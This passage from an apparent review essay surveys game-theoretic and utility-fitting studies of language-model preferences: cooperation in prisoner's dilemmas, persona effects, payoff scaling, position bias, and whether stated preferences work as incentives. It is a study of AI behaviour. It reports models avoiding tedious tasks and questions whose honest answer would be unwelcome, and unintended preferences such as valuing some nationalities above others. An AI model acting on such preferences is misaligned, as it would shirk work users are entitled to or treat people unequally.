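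Models can also have difficulty forming the expectation. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models had to work out from past rounds which of two types of opponent they faced. In the hardest version, the types differed only in their payoffs. A model had to calculate how each type would play in equilibrium, estimate from the history how the opponent was playing, and pick the closer match. Models were reliable when the steps were separate but could fail when they had to combine them. A model that misjudges its opponent may make choices that look like evidence of unusual values.

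### Cooperation that barely responds to payoffs

Letting the players move in turn is one way to remove expectations from a decision. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. They asked GPT-4o what it would do in each position and how likely another participant was to cooperate there. The table averages 50 sessions with six sets of payoffs, and the human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

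| Decision | People cooperate | People expect | GPT-4o cooperates | GPT-4o expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 30% | 33% | 97% | 53% |
| After the other cooperated | 31% | 28% | 98% | 67% |
| After the other defected | 6% | 11% | 2% | 33% |

As first movers, people cooperated between 18% and 43% of the time, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o cooperated between 94% and 100% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o largely ignores incentives and that its actions are inconsistent with its beliefs.

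The evidence for inconsistency is weak, because a player can cooperate more than it expects others to without contradicting itself. If others behaved as GPT-4o expects on average, cooperating first would earn more than defecting in three of the six payoff sets and only about one point less in two others.

The second mover's choices are easier to interpret because they don't depend on what it expects the other player to do. In the payoff set with the strongest temptation, answering cooperation with cooperation gives both players 45 points, while defecting gives the second mover 90 and the other player 10. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, cooperating here requires an aversion to being ahead that is greater than 45/80, or about 0.56. The other five sets require less. So a player with an aversion of 0.6 could calculate every payoff correctly and still cooperate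 in all six sets, which would look like indifference to incentives. A set in which cooperation gave each player only 30 points would raise the requirement to 0.75 and test whether GPT-4o would stop cooperating.

GPT-4o responded to payoffs in the ultimatum game. It accepted at least 96% of unequal offers when they gave it 20 points or more, but only 54% when they gave it 15 and refusing would have given each player 10.

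*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence of cooperation that doesn't depend on payoffs. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer directly, while Llama-8B almost always defected. The study traces the larger models' cooperation to how the prompt presented the game, not to its payoffs. When the models reasoned step by step first, Llama-70B switched to almost constant defection, and the two Qwen models moved in the same direction but varied a lot between runs. The models may have answered from habit until they worked through the payoffs. That explanation is simpler than concern for the other player, which reasoning would have had to remove.

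Lu and colleagues found a similar contrast between models. OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, cooperated close to 0% of the time on the same tasks, except in the ultimatum game, where they accepted offers. They also expected little cooperation from others, so both their choices and their stated beliefs are consistent with selfishness.

### Training a model on a known utility function

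Lu and colleagues summarised GPT-4o's choices with a formula that extends Fehr and Schmidt's. It keeps the weights on envy (α) and guilt (β) and adds a weight (κ) on what the player would earn if the other player used the same strategy, a version of Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. The estimates for GPT-4o were α = 0.04, β = 0.61 and κ = 0.05, compared with 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10 for people. Lu and colleagues warn that these numbers describe GPT-4o's choices and may not correspond to anything inside the model.

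They then trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 solved examples each, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas. The solutions for one version maximised its own expected payoff. Those for the other gave equal weight to this payoff and to the Kantian term. Because the functions behind the examples were known, the results also test whether the estimates can recover them:

| Version | Values used in training (α, β, κ) | Estimates from later choices (α, β, κ) |
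|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0, 0, 0 | −0.03, 0.22, 0.17 |
| Moral | 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.01, 0.44, 0.41 |

The estimate of κ for the moral version is reasonably close, but both versions' choices appear to reflect guilt, which the training function did not include. Buchanan and Foster came much closer in a similar check with no other player. The estimates here pool three games, only one of which appeared in training, so the training may not have carried over fully. In the trust game, for example, the selfish version returned money 55% of the time, although keeping it all always paid more.

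In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the selfish version never cooperated as second mover but always cooperated as first mover, even when its stated expectations made defection more profitable. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from the training data, which contained many cases where cooperating first was the best choice. If they are right, the model learned to open with cooperation, and this habit may appear in the formula as guilt and morality.

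The selfish version hadn't adopted the expectations behind its training examples either. The solution in every example assumed that others cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. When asked later, the model gave 50%, 50% and 46%.

Training still had effects beyond the original games. In a simulated market with two sellers, the untrained GPT-4o charged the most and the moral version the least when prompts encouraged high prices. When prompts stressed competition, the selfish version charged the price that standard theory predicts for selfish competitors, and the moral version charged less.

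### Fixing the values to estimate the reasoning

Some researchers instead assume what a player values and estimate how it reasons. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, fitted such models to play in three classic games and found deeper reasoning in OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models than in three standard ones.

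*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated an average depth of reasoning, τ, from 30 trials of each game. Because the method treats a player's payoff as its utility, every level above 0 leans towards defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If precision is high, only level-0 players cooperate, and the predicted cooperation rate is 0.5 × exp(−τ).

In the basic competitive game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, o1 had the highest reasoning depth in the main results, at 4.74. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its depth was only 0.14, which at high precision corresponds to cooperating about 43% of the time. It would be strange if o1 reasoned deeply in one game and barely at all in a simpler one. It may have given some weight to the other player's payoff. If a method equates utility with a player's own payoff, it can only represent that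 weight as shallow reasoning or noise.

Xu and colleagues (2026) studied expectations more directly in *Escaping the Nash Trap*. According to Abels and colleagues, they used models' choices in games with a payoff table to infer the models' hidden assumptions about how their opponents reason. Such estimates could help show whether a model defects because it is selfish or because it misjudges its opponent.

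### Inverse game theory

Inverse game theory works backward from players' actions to utilities that would explain them, whereas ordinary game theory predicts actions from utilities. It extends inverse reinforcement learning, which does the same for a single decision maker making a sequence of choices.

The inverse problem is harder when there is another player, because the researcher has to assume what the model expects that player to do before calculating what an action was worth. Researchers often assume equilibrium, meaning that each player responds to what the other actually does. Suppose a model cooperates half the time in the prisoner's dilemma above, which the logit rule treats as indifference. If it correctly expects others like itself to cooperate half the time, its w is 0.43. But if it expects 90% cooperation, its w is 0.61, and if it expects 10%, its w is 0.28, so a researcher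 who wrongly assumes equilibrium will misjudge the model's values.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels and colleagues avoid this difficulty by telling the language model exactly how its partner will act. Their Preference-Behavior Model then jointly estimates the language model's values, planning and errors.

The first step is a utility function. Let X and Y be the total payoffs of the player and its partner, and E an environmental outcome that is never added to anyone's payoff. The function is

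U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − g|X − Y| + vE]/10.

Here m is the weight on payoffs, a is the share of that weight given to the partner, g is the aversion to a gap between the payoffs, and v is the weight on the environment. A negative g means the player likes inequality. The weights m, g and v must satisfy m + |g| + v = 1, because doubling all three would have the same effect as doubling the precision. Unless m = 0, the function is impartial only if a = ½, since otherwise swapping X and Y can change its value.

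The second step is to calculate the value of each action. Suppose each token a player contributes in a public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to the player and gives its partner 0.8. Each token contributed then costs the player 0.4. Let a be the weight the player puts on its partner's payoff and 1 − a the weight on its own. If the partner's contribution is fixed and only payoffs matter, the player contributes when 0.8a > 0.4(1 − a), or when a is above one third.

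If the partner instead copies the player's previous contribution, even a selfish player may contribute. Giving a token now loses the player 0.4 but gains 0.8 in the next round, so contributing is worthwhile when the discount factor δ is above 0.5. A selfish player that considers only the current round would still give nothing. The model represents short-sightedness with two parameters. In every decision, δ reduces the value of later rounds, while ω is the probability that the player ignores later rounds altogether in a given decision.

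The third step turns the values of the actions into probabilities, using the logit rule with precision λ. A repetition term b raises or lowers the score of whatever action the player took last. Finally, with probability ε, the player lapses and picks one of the 11 possible amounts at random. Writing P(far) and P(near) for the probabilities with and without looking ahead, the model predicts an action with probability

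(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(far) + ω × P(near)] + ε/11.

Suppose a selfish player would contribute all 10 tokens with probability 0.90 if they look ahead and 0.02 if they don't. With ω = 0.2 and ε = 0.11, the predicted probability of contributing all 10 is 0.89 × (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.02) + 0.01, or about 65%.

### Estimating all the parts together

The likelihood of a set of parameters is the product of the probabilities that the set gives to the observed actions. Bayesian estimation multiplies this by a prior, which is how plausible the set was beforehand. The result, the posterior, shows how plausible the set is given the choices. Abels and colleagues drew many sets of parameters from the posterior and used the median of each parameter as their estimate. If low contributions fit both a selfish player and a short-sighted one, the draws include both, and the estimate of a becomes less certain.

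Varying the scenarios can reduce this uncertainty. With the copying partner above, a selfish player with δ = 0.45 and one who never looks ahead both contribute nothing. If the two returns are raised to 0.9 each, a contribution loses the player 0.1 at first and brings in 0.9 later, so only the player with δ = 0.45 contributes.

The priors favour good planning. Their expected values are about 0.8 for the discount factor, 20% for the chance of ignoring the future and 20% for the lapse rate. But they make all combinations of m, |g| and v equally likely. When unusual values and poor planning explain the data equally well, the priors therefore tend to favour unusual values.

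### Three models in three dilemmas

Abels and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played with a scripted partner for one to five rounds, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round. There were three games:

- In the public goods game, contributions raise the players' combined earnings in most scenarios but cost the contributor. They help the environment in some scenarios and harm it in others, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment.
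- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. Contributing can be selfish here. If 5 tokens are missing and there is a 90% risk of losing everything, covering the shortfall leaves a player with 5 tokens, while giving nothing leaves an average of 1.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock, and each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises. Restraint can be selfish too. In one version, a selfish player whose partner uses 4 units of effort should use only 4 of its own 10.

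The prompt stated the partner's rule, such as always giving the same amount, copying the player's last choice, or punishing a low contribution for one round. Each model faced 500 scenarios per game, including 100 that it faced ten times each to measure how much its choices varied.

The models played either without a persona or with one of 24. The personas described priorities in words, such as caring only about one's own material outcome or only about the environment. One persona was indifferent to everything, so only the other 23 had a definite target for the weights.

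The same models also completed 15 elicitation instruments with 220 menus. Ten of the instruments were established tests, including dictator choices and the social value orientation lists. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these answers. Because the tasks had no later rounds, the fit kept only precision and lapses from the choice rule.

### Impartial in the tests, selfish in the games

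Without a persona, the two sets of estimates were very different. All three models gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's in the elicitation tasks, but gave the partner's payoff a weight close to zero in every game. Concern for the payoff gap was near zero in both settings. With the environment held constant, the elicited function is close to the impartial total, while the function fitted to the games is close to the player's own payoff.

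The weight on the environment also fell. It was high for every model in the elicitation tasks and lower in all three games. In the common-pool game, it was close to zero for every model.

These functions predict different behaviour. In the public goods game, if the environment is unaffected, a player who maximises total earnings, counting both players' equally, contributes everything, while a selfish player whose partner's contribution is fixed contributes nothing. Abels and colleagues used the elicited functions to predict choices in the last round. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

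Short-sighted planning can't explain this gap, because in the last round there are no later rounds to plan for. Wrong expectations about the partner probably don't explain it either. The prompt stated the partner's rule, although a model could have misread it.

The settings also differed in other ways. The recipient in the elicitation tasks was often passive, while the partner in the games received 10 tokens of its own each round. In the elicitation tasks, the environmental outcome was a donation to a charity or the retirement of emission permits. In the games, it was a number of abstract units. The models also answered the elicitation tasks with low reasoning effort. If they reasoned more in the games, the extra reasoning could have made them more selfish, as it did with the larger models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. The results show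 that the elicited weights don't carry over to the games, but not which of these differences is responsible.

### How closely the models followed personas

With personas, the estimated weights broadly matched the instructions. They correlated with the intended weights at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. Lu and colleagues had less success with GPT-4o, which kept cooperating at high rates whether the prompt described it as selfish or moral.

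The models distinguished extreme instructions much better than moderate ones. In the games, personas with intended payoff weights of one third and one half had average estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48. The estimates also varied by game. The persona that cared only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

The elicitation tasks seem to overstate concern for the environment. For personas meant to give the environment no weight, the average estimate was 0.21 in these tasks and 0.03 in the games. This may explain some of the high environmental weights that the models showed without a persona.

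### Predicting choices in another game

Abels and colleagues then tested whether all these parameters improve predictions. They fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios in a game and predicted the rest. The full model predicted better than a version that fixed the weights at their intended values and estimated only planning and error. It also predicted better than a version that estimated the weights but assumed near-perfect planning and choice. Estimating the weights and estimating planning and error therefore both improve prediction, though this doesn't prove that the model separates them correctly.

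A harder test applied all the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to another. The baseline was a player that follows the persona's intended weights and almost always takes the best action. In most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma, the transferred model matched the language model's actual choice more often than the baseline did. It did slightly worse than the baseline at predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and at predicting Muse's choices in the public goods game with parameters fitted in the common-pool game.

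The transferred model also gave higher probabilities than the comparison player to the choices the language model made. This is a weak result because the comparison player puts almost all its probability on one action, so it incurs a large penalty whenever the language model chooses another. Predictions of the resulting payoffs and environmental effects were mixed.

These scores average over the 23 personas with definite targets and leave out play without a persona, so they concern instructed preferences. A model told in both games to care only about the environment should behave similarly in both, even if it has no lasting preference of its own. Some of the consistency goes beyond the instructions, however. For the weight on inequality, estimates from different games usually matched each other more closely than they matched the intended weights, so the models seem to have departed from their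 instructions in similar ways across games.

The evidence for uninstructed models is narrower. All three gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in any game, but their environmental weights changed from game to game, and there are no transfer scores for this condition.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating values and decision-making together may not separate them uniquely. Their utility function also leaves out other motives, such as reciprocity for its own sake. They tested only three models in short games, with one description of each game and one wording of each persona. The partners followed known, scripted rules. With an unknown or adaptive partner, researchers would again have to estimate what the model expects, and any mistake could distort the estimated values.

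## Whether fitted preferences hold under new wording and in new tasks

A preference is stable across settings if a utility function fitted to choices in some of them predicts choices in the others. Abels and colleagues found that weights fitted to one-shot menus did not carry over to games. Such a failure counts against a model only if its choices should have been the same in both settings.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

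Some changes to a prompt, such as translating it into French or writing $5 as 500 cents, leave the outcomes, the players and the user's request the same. If a chooser's utility depends only on who gets what, these changes should not affect how often it chooses each option.

Other changes alter something the chooser may reasonably care about, so its choice can change even though its preferences stay the same. Suppose a player values outcomes by the weighted sum (1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff, with a = 0.4 for a friend and a = 0.1 for a stranger. It can keep $10 and leave the other person nothing, or take $6 and give the other person $8. With a friend, sharing is worth 6.8 and keeping everything is worth 6, so it shares. With a stranger, sharing is worth 6.2 and keeping everything is worth 9, so it keeps everything.

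The user's request can matter in the same way. Llama 4 Scout made near-zero offers as an adviser and near-half offers as a player, perhaps because an adviser is supposed to serve someone else's aims. A change of story is harder to classify. A landlord cutting the rent and a dictator splitting a pot may face the same arithmetic, but people have different ideas about what a landlord owes a tenant.

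If a welfare function's weights may change with every story, the function can fit any set of choices and so can't predict new ones. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which features of a story may change the weights, and then check that each feature has the same effect in new prompts. For example, a model that gives more to friends when prompted in English should also do so when prompted in French.

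*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) measured how often models chose a premium option when the prompt stressed either pleasure or function. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised premium choices by 248%, which is reasonable because someone buying a treat probably wants something nicer. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised them by 36%. This is closer to a framing effect, since the card doesn't change what the buyer gets, though people show it too.

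### Multiplying the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma

Two related studies varied the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were penalties, which the prompt told players to minimise. The table lists each player's own penalty first.

| | Other picks A | Other picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player picks A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Player picks B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

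Option A is defection, because it gives the player a lower penalty whatever the other player does. Option B is cooperation. Multiplying every number by ten doesn't change which option is preferred by a selfish player, one who minimises the total penalty, or one with Fehr and Schmidt's aversion to unequal outcomes. Doubling the pot in a dictator game likewise leaves the comparison between options the same.

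*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, with the penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no clear pattern.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, five languages and five newer models. Each model played against a copy of itself, and one line in the prompt told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show how much more often, in percentage points, a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish.

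| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Some gap between the lowest and highest cooperation rates would appear by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and compared the real gap with the shuffled ones. For all five models, the real gap was larger than chance would plausibly produce. The average rate across the models varied by only 15.4 points between scales, less than the rates of three of the individual models, because some models became more cooperative where others became less so.

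These shifts could occur even if preferences are stable, because under the logit rule with a fixed precision, smaller payoffs push choices towards 50/50. But Qwen's choices at the two smallest scales were far from 50/50, since the persona changed its cooperation rate by 91 points.

A player may also value something that doesn't grow with the payoffs. Suppose a player would accept up to 3 extra penalty points to cooperate, for its own sake. In a single round, cooperating adds 2 points against a cooperator and 4 against a defector. If the payoffs are a tenth as large, it adds 0.2 or 0.4, so the player always cooperates, and if they are ten times as large, it adds 20 or 40, so the player never does. Such a player is consistent but becomes less cooperative as the stakes rise. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano mostly became more cooperative.

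Another possible explanation for the negative persona effects is that the models sometimes read the penalties as rewards. If the numbers in the first table were points to win, option B would be better for a selfish player, who would get 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0, depending on the other player's choice. Two players who wanted a high total would both pick A. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the labels swapped. A model that misread the penalties would therefore appear to cooperate when told to be selfish and to defect when told to be cooperative. All five models showed this pattern at the smallest scales, and Qwen and Grok showed it at the larger ones too.

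The mistake is easy to make, since even the December 2025 study orders the numbers as rewards in its method section and treats them as penalties in its results. The Arabic and Chinese prompts in both studies' shared framework probably make it easier still, because they describe penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. That wording can't fully explain Qwen's persona effect, which was −67.9 points even at the larger scales. All five languages have equal weight in the averages, so a complete reversal in only two of them would produce an effect of −40 points at most.

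Han and colleagues checked that their software scored the options correctly, but this doesn't test whether the models understood them. They suggest several other causes for the change in fitted preferences, including differences in training and the way models represent decimals, and say that their design can't separate them. If misreading is one cause, the fitted preferences changed partly because the model understood the game differently, and its values may have stayed the same.

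The effect of language is also hard to interpret. Within each model, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and the most cooperative language differed from model to model. Because the Arabic and Chinese prompts state the goal differently, some of these differences may come from the instructions rather than the language. The December 2025 study doesn't resolve this, because its main text links Vietnamese prompts with defection, while its appendix links them with the highest rate of unconditional cooperation.

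### Fitting utilities to pairs of outcomes

Games involve rules that a model can misread. A simpler method is to describe two outcomes, ask which the model prefers, and repeat this for many pairs. Researchers then look for one number per outcome that best reproduces the answers. A common choice is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which adds normally distributed noise to each comparison. If the noise is the same for every pair, the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is

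P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/s),

where u is an outcome's utility, s is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a model prefers A to B in 84% of draws and B to C in 84%. Each figure implies a utility gap of about one standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. The gap between A and C should then be about two standard deviations, so the model should prefer A to C in about 98% of draws. Researchers can test such predictions by leaving some pairs out of the fit.

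The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 100 to all of them wouldn't change its output. A negative utility therefore doesn't mean the model would rather the outcome didn't happen. The utilities also don't measure how much work, if any, the model would do to bring the outcome about.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a wide range of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They found that the stated preferences of more capable models fitted a utility function more closely. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge in models as they grow more capable, and that researchers should examine and shape these values directly. Developers hadn't intended some of the preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

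A utility function that predicts choices between new pairs has passed only an easy test of transfer, because the new questions have the same form as those used to fit it. Chawla and colleagues also found that mixtures of rankings often predict such choices at least as well as a single ranking does. The claim that the utilities are values that shape a model's decisions needs evidence from other tasks.

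### Rewards that didn't improve the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such evidence in the quality of models' writing. They tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time in four areas. In three areas, the outcomes were saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality or animals of a given species. In the fourth, they were political policies. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each language model and area.

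The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the left-out pairs on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. This is partly to be expected, because a model that prefers saving more lives is easy to predict. Accuracy was highest for religions, at 98.6%, where every model's top three outcomes saved 1,000 people and its bottom three saved one. It was lowest for policies, at 92.1%, which don't specify a number of people saved.

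Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, compared the two pieces in both orders and decided by majority vote.

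If the rankings worked as incentives, the pieces written for highly ranked outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. To check that quality could change at all, Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts:

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
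| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

Effort instructions produced a statistically clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while high-ranked outcomes did so in none. Any average effect of a high-ranked outcome is therefore small. More than half of the 8,400 high-low comparisons ended in a tie. Even at the top of the interval, the high-ranked side would win about 25% of all comparisons and lose about 21%.

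A larger effect for the most extreme outcomes is harder to rule out. Across all pairs, a wider utility gap didn't reliably increase the share of wins. But when Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs into ten groups by the size of the gap, the high-ranked side did best in the group with the widest gaps, winning 57.3%. This is weak evidence, because each group had fewer than 400 decided comparisons and there were ten groups to choose from. A new experiment could test for the larger effect by using only outcomes from the very top and bottom of each ranking.

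### What the null result excludes

The other comparisons rule out several simple explanations. The judges could detect better work, since they favoured the pieces written under effort instructions. The models weren't already doing their best, because the same instructions produced better work than the prompt about the children's hospital did. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since harmful ones made the work worse even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference on the essay task, the only one where Zhou and Ackerman tried it.

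One reply is that a preference can guide choices without increasing effort. A person may always pick tea over coffee but not write a better essay to win a cup of tea. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 40% to 60% and costs the writer 1 unit of utility. The effort is worthwhile only if

0.2 × (value of the outcome) > 1,

which means that the outcome must be worth more than 5. A writer who values two outcomes at 2 and 4 will make no extra effort for either, and one who values them at 6 and 20 will make it for both. In both cases the writer has a clear preference, but it doesn't show in the work.

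The reply is plausible here because most of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving one person's life. Someone who would rather save 1,000 people than one might try equally hard for both. But the reply doesn't apply to the political policies, where the low-ranked outcomes included a national abortion ban and a wider death penalty. Higher utility didn't reliably improve the work there either. The harmful outcomes would be the best test of whether very bad outcomes reduce effort, but Zhou and Ackerman chose them separately and did not place them in the models' rankings, so the decline in quality may come from safety training instead of a preference.

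Unlike the rewards, the effort instructions also change what the user is asking for. The models responded to them by writing more, adding 17 words to the average essay and 66 to the average incident report, and the judges tended to favour longer pieces. The prompt also told the models to focus solely on the task. An assistant that simply does what the user asks would therefore follow the effort instruction and ignore the reward, whatever it had answered when asked to choose between outcomes. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor.

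Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't work as incentives, so preferences that look misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. They have good evidence for the first claim, but only for the quality of writing. The second claim needs more care, because a model that ranked some nationalities above others could do harm when asked to allocate aid, even if it would never write a better essay to help the people it favoured. They also acknowledge that cost kept them from testing the most capable models.

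### Models that had to do the task they chose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks. Each model had to name the task it preferred and then do it, so the choice had an immediate consequence. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same length of output, models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This tendency was stronger in more capable models, especially among those that always reason before answering. A general preference for short answers can't explain this difference, but a wish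 to avoid errors could, because a longer list of conversions gives a model more chances to get one wrong, whereas a metaphor has no single right answer.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora and fell into nine categories. Wang and colleagues created the other 20, which they call "leisure" questions, by letting models write about anything they liked and having Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category, and all 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgments and requests for recommendations. Models also avoided questions to which they thought an honest answer would be unwelcome.

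The leisure result may mean that the models prefer these topics, or that they pick questions for which they already have a likely answer. A language model wrote these questions and people wrote the others, so the models may also have responded to differences in style.

The last experiment offered work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. They agreed with one another less than they had about the Quora questions.

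Wang and colleagues argue that these preferences are revealed rather than stated because the models do the tasks they choose. The time and effort a task takes give people a reason to choose carefully, but whether a language model has such a reason is part of what is in dispute. Still, these choices determined what the models did next, unlike choices between imaginary outcomes. The choices don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result, because a model may reliably pick one task over another and do both equally well. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the work.

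### Position bias and the growth of coherence

The order of the options often had a large effect here too. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's position bias as a constant added to the log-odds of choosing the first option. They reported it in Elo points, the scale used in chess ratings, where a gap of 400 means odds of 10 to 1.

| Model | Bias towards the first question | Bias towards the first work task |
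|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +483 | +964 |
| Mistral Large | −244 | +716 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | −639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −284 | +196 |
| GPT-5.4 | −62 | −78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | +16 |

When Llama 3.3 70B had no preference between two work tasks, the odds that it would choose the first were about 257 to 1. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option when choosing between questions and the first when choosing between work tasks. Models that reasoned before choosing had much smaller biases on average.

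Position bias also complicates the claim that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. Wang and colleagues measured incoherence by how often a model's choices among three options formed a cycle. On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the share of cycles. This agrees with what Mazeika and colleagues found for stated preferences.

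But a model that mostly picks options by their position can produce cycles without having inconsistent values. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for the questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the work tasks, leaving out seven models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

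They consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave. But the cause matters for learning whether more capable models have more coherent values, since part of the trend may only reflect their weaker position bias. Their measure of preference strength is more informative on this question because it removes the estimated position bias. It also rose with capability, with correlations of 0.51 for the questions and 0.55 for the work tasks.

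Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) also compared revealed with stated preferences in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* According to Wang and colleagues, they found only moderate coherence within each model. A model that is highly coherent on one type of question may therefore be less coherent on another.

### When stated preferences predict behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared models' preferences with several kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences matched the models' advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

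Advice about donations is close to the original test, because the model again chooses between two causes. Task performance is a more demanding test, because the preference has to affect how the model works when nobody has asked it to choose. So far, the evidence for transfer is strongest when the new task also requires a choice.

Even then, a model's actions may not match its stated values. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between the values models stated and the actions they chose in light of those values. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that different models state almost identical values but often act differently from what they say. The models' statements could agree because the models share a way of talking about values, whether or not those values guide what they do.

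## What it means to say that a model has a goal

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use the word "goal" in at least four senses. A utility function that predicts a model's choices may be enough to show that the model has a goal in one of these senses, but almost irrelevant to whether it has one in another.

### Four readings of "goal"

On the summary reading, a utility function is only a compact description of choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view of economics in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, break it down into three claims: only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory, two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory, and economists should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. On this reading, "the model wants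 a high total payoff" means that its choices are the ones that maximise the total, and there is no further question about whether it really wants anything. Cook and colleagues come close to this position when they deny that LLMs want anything but still estimate their preferences.

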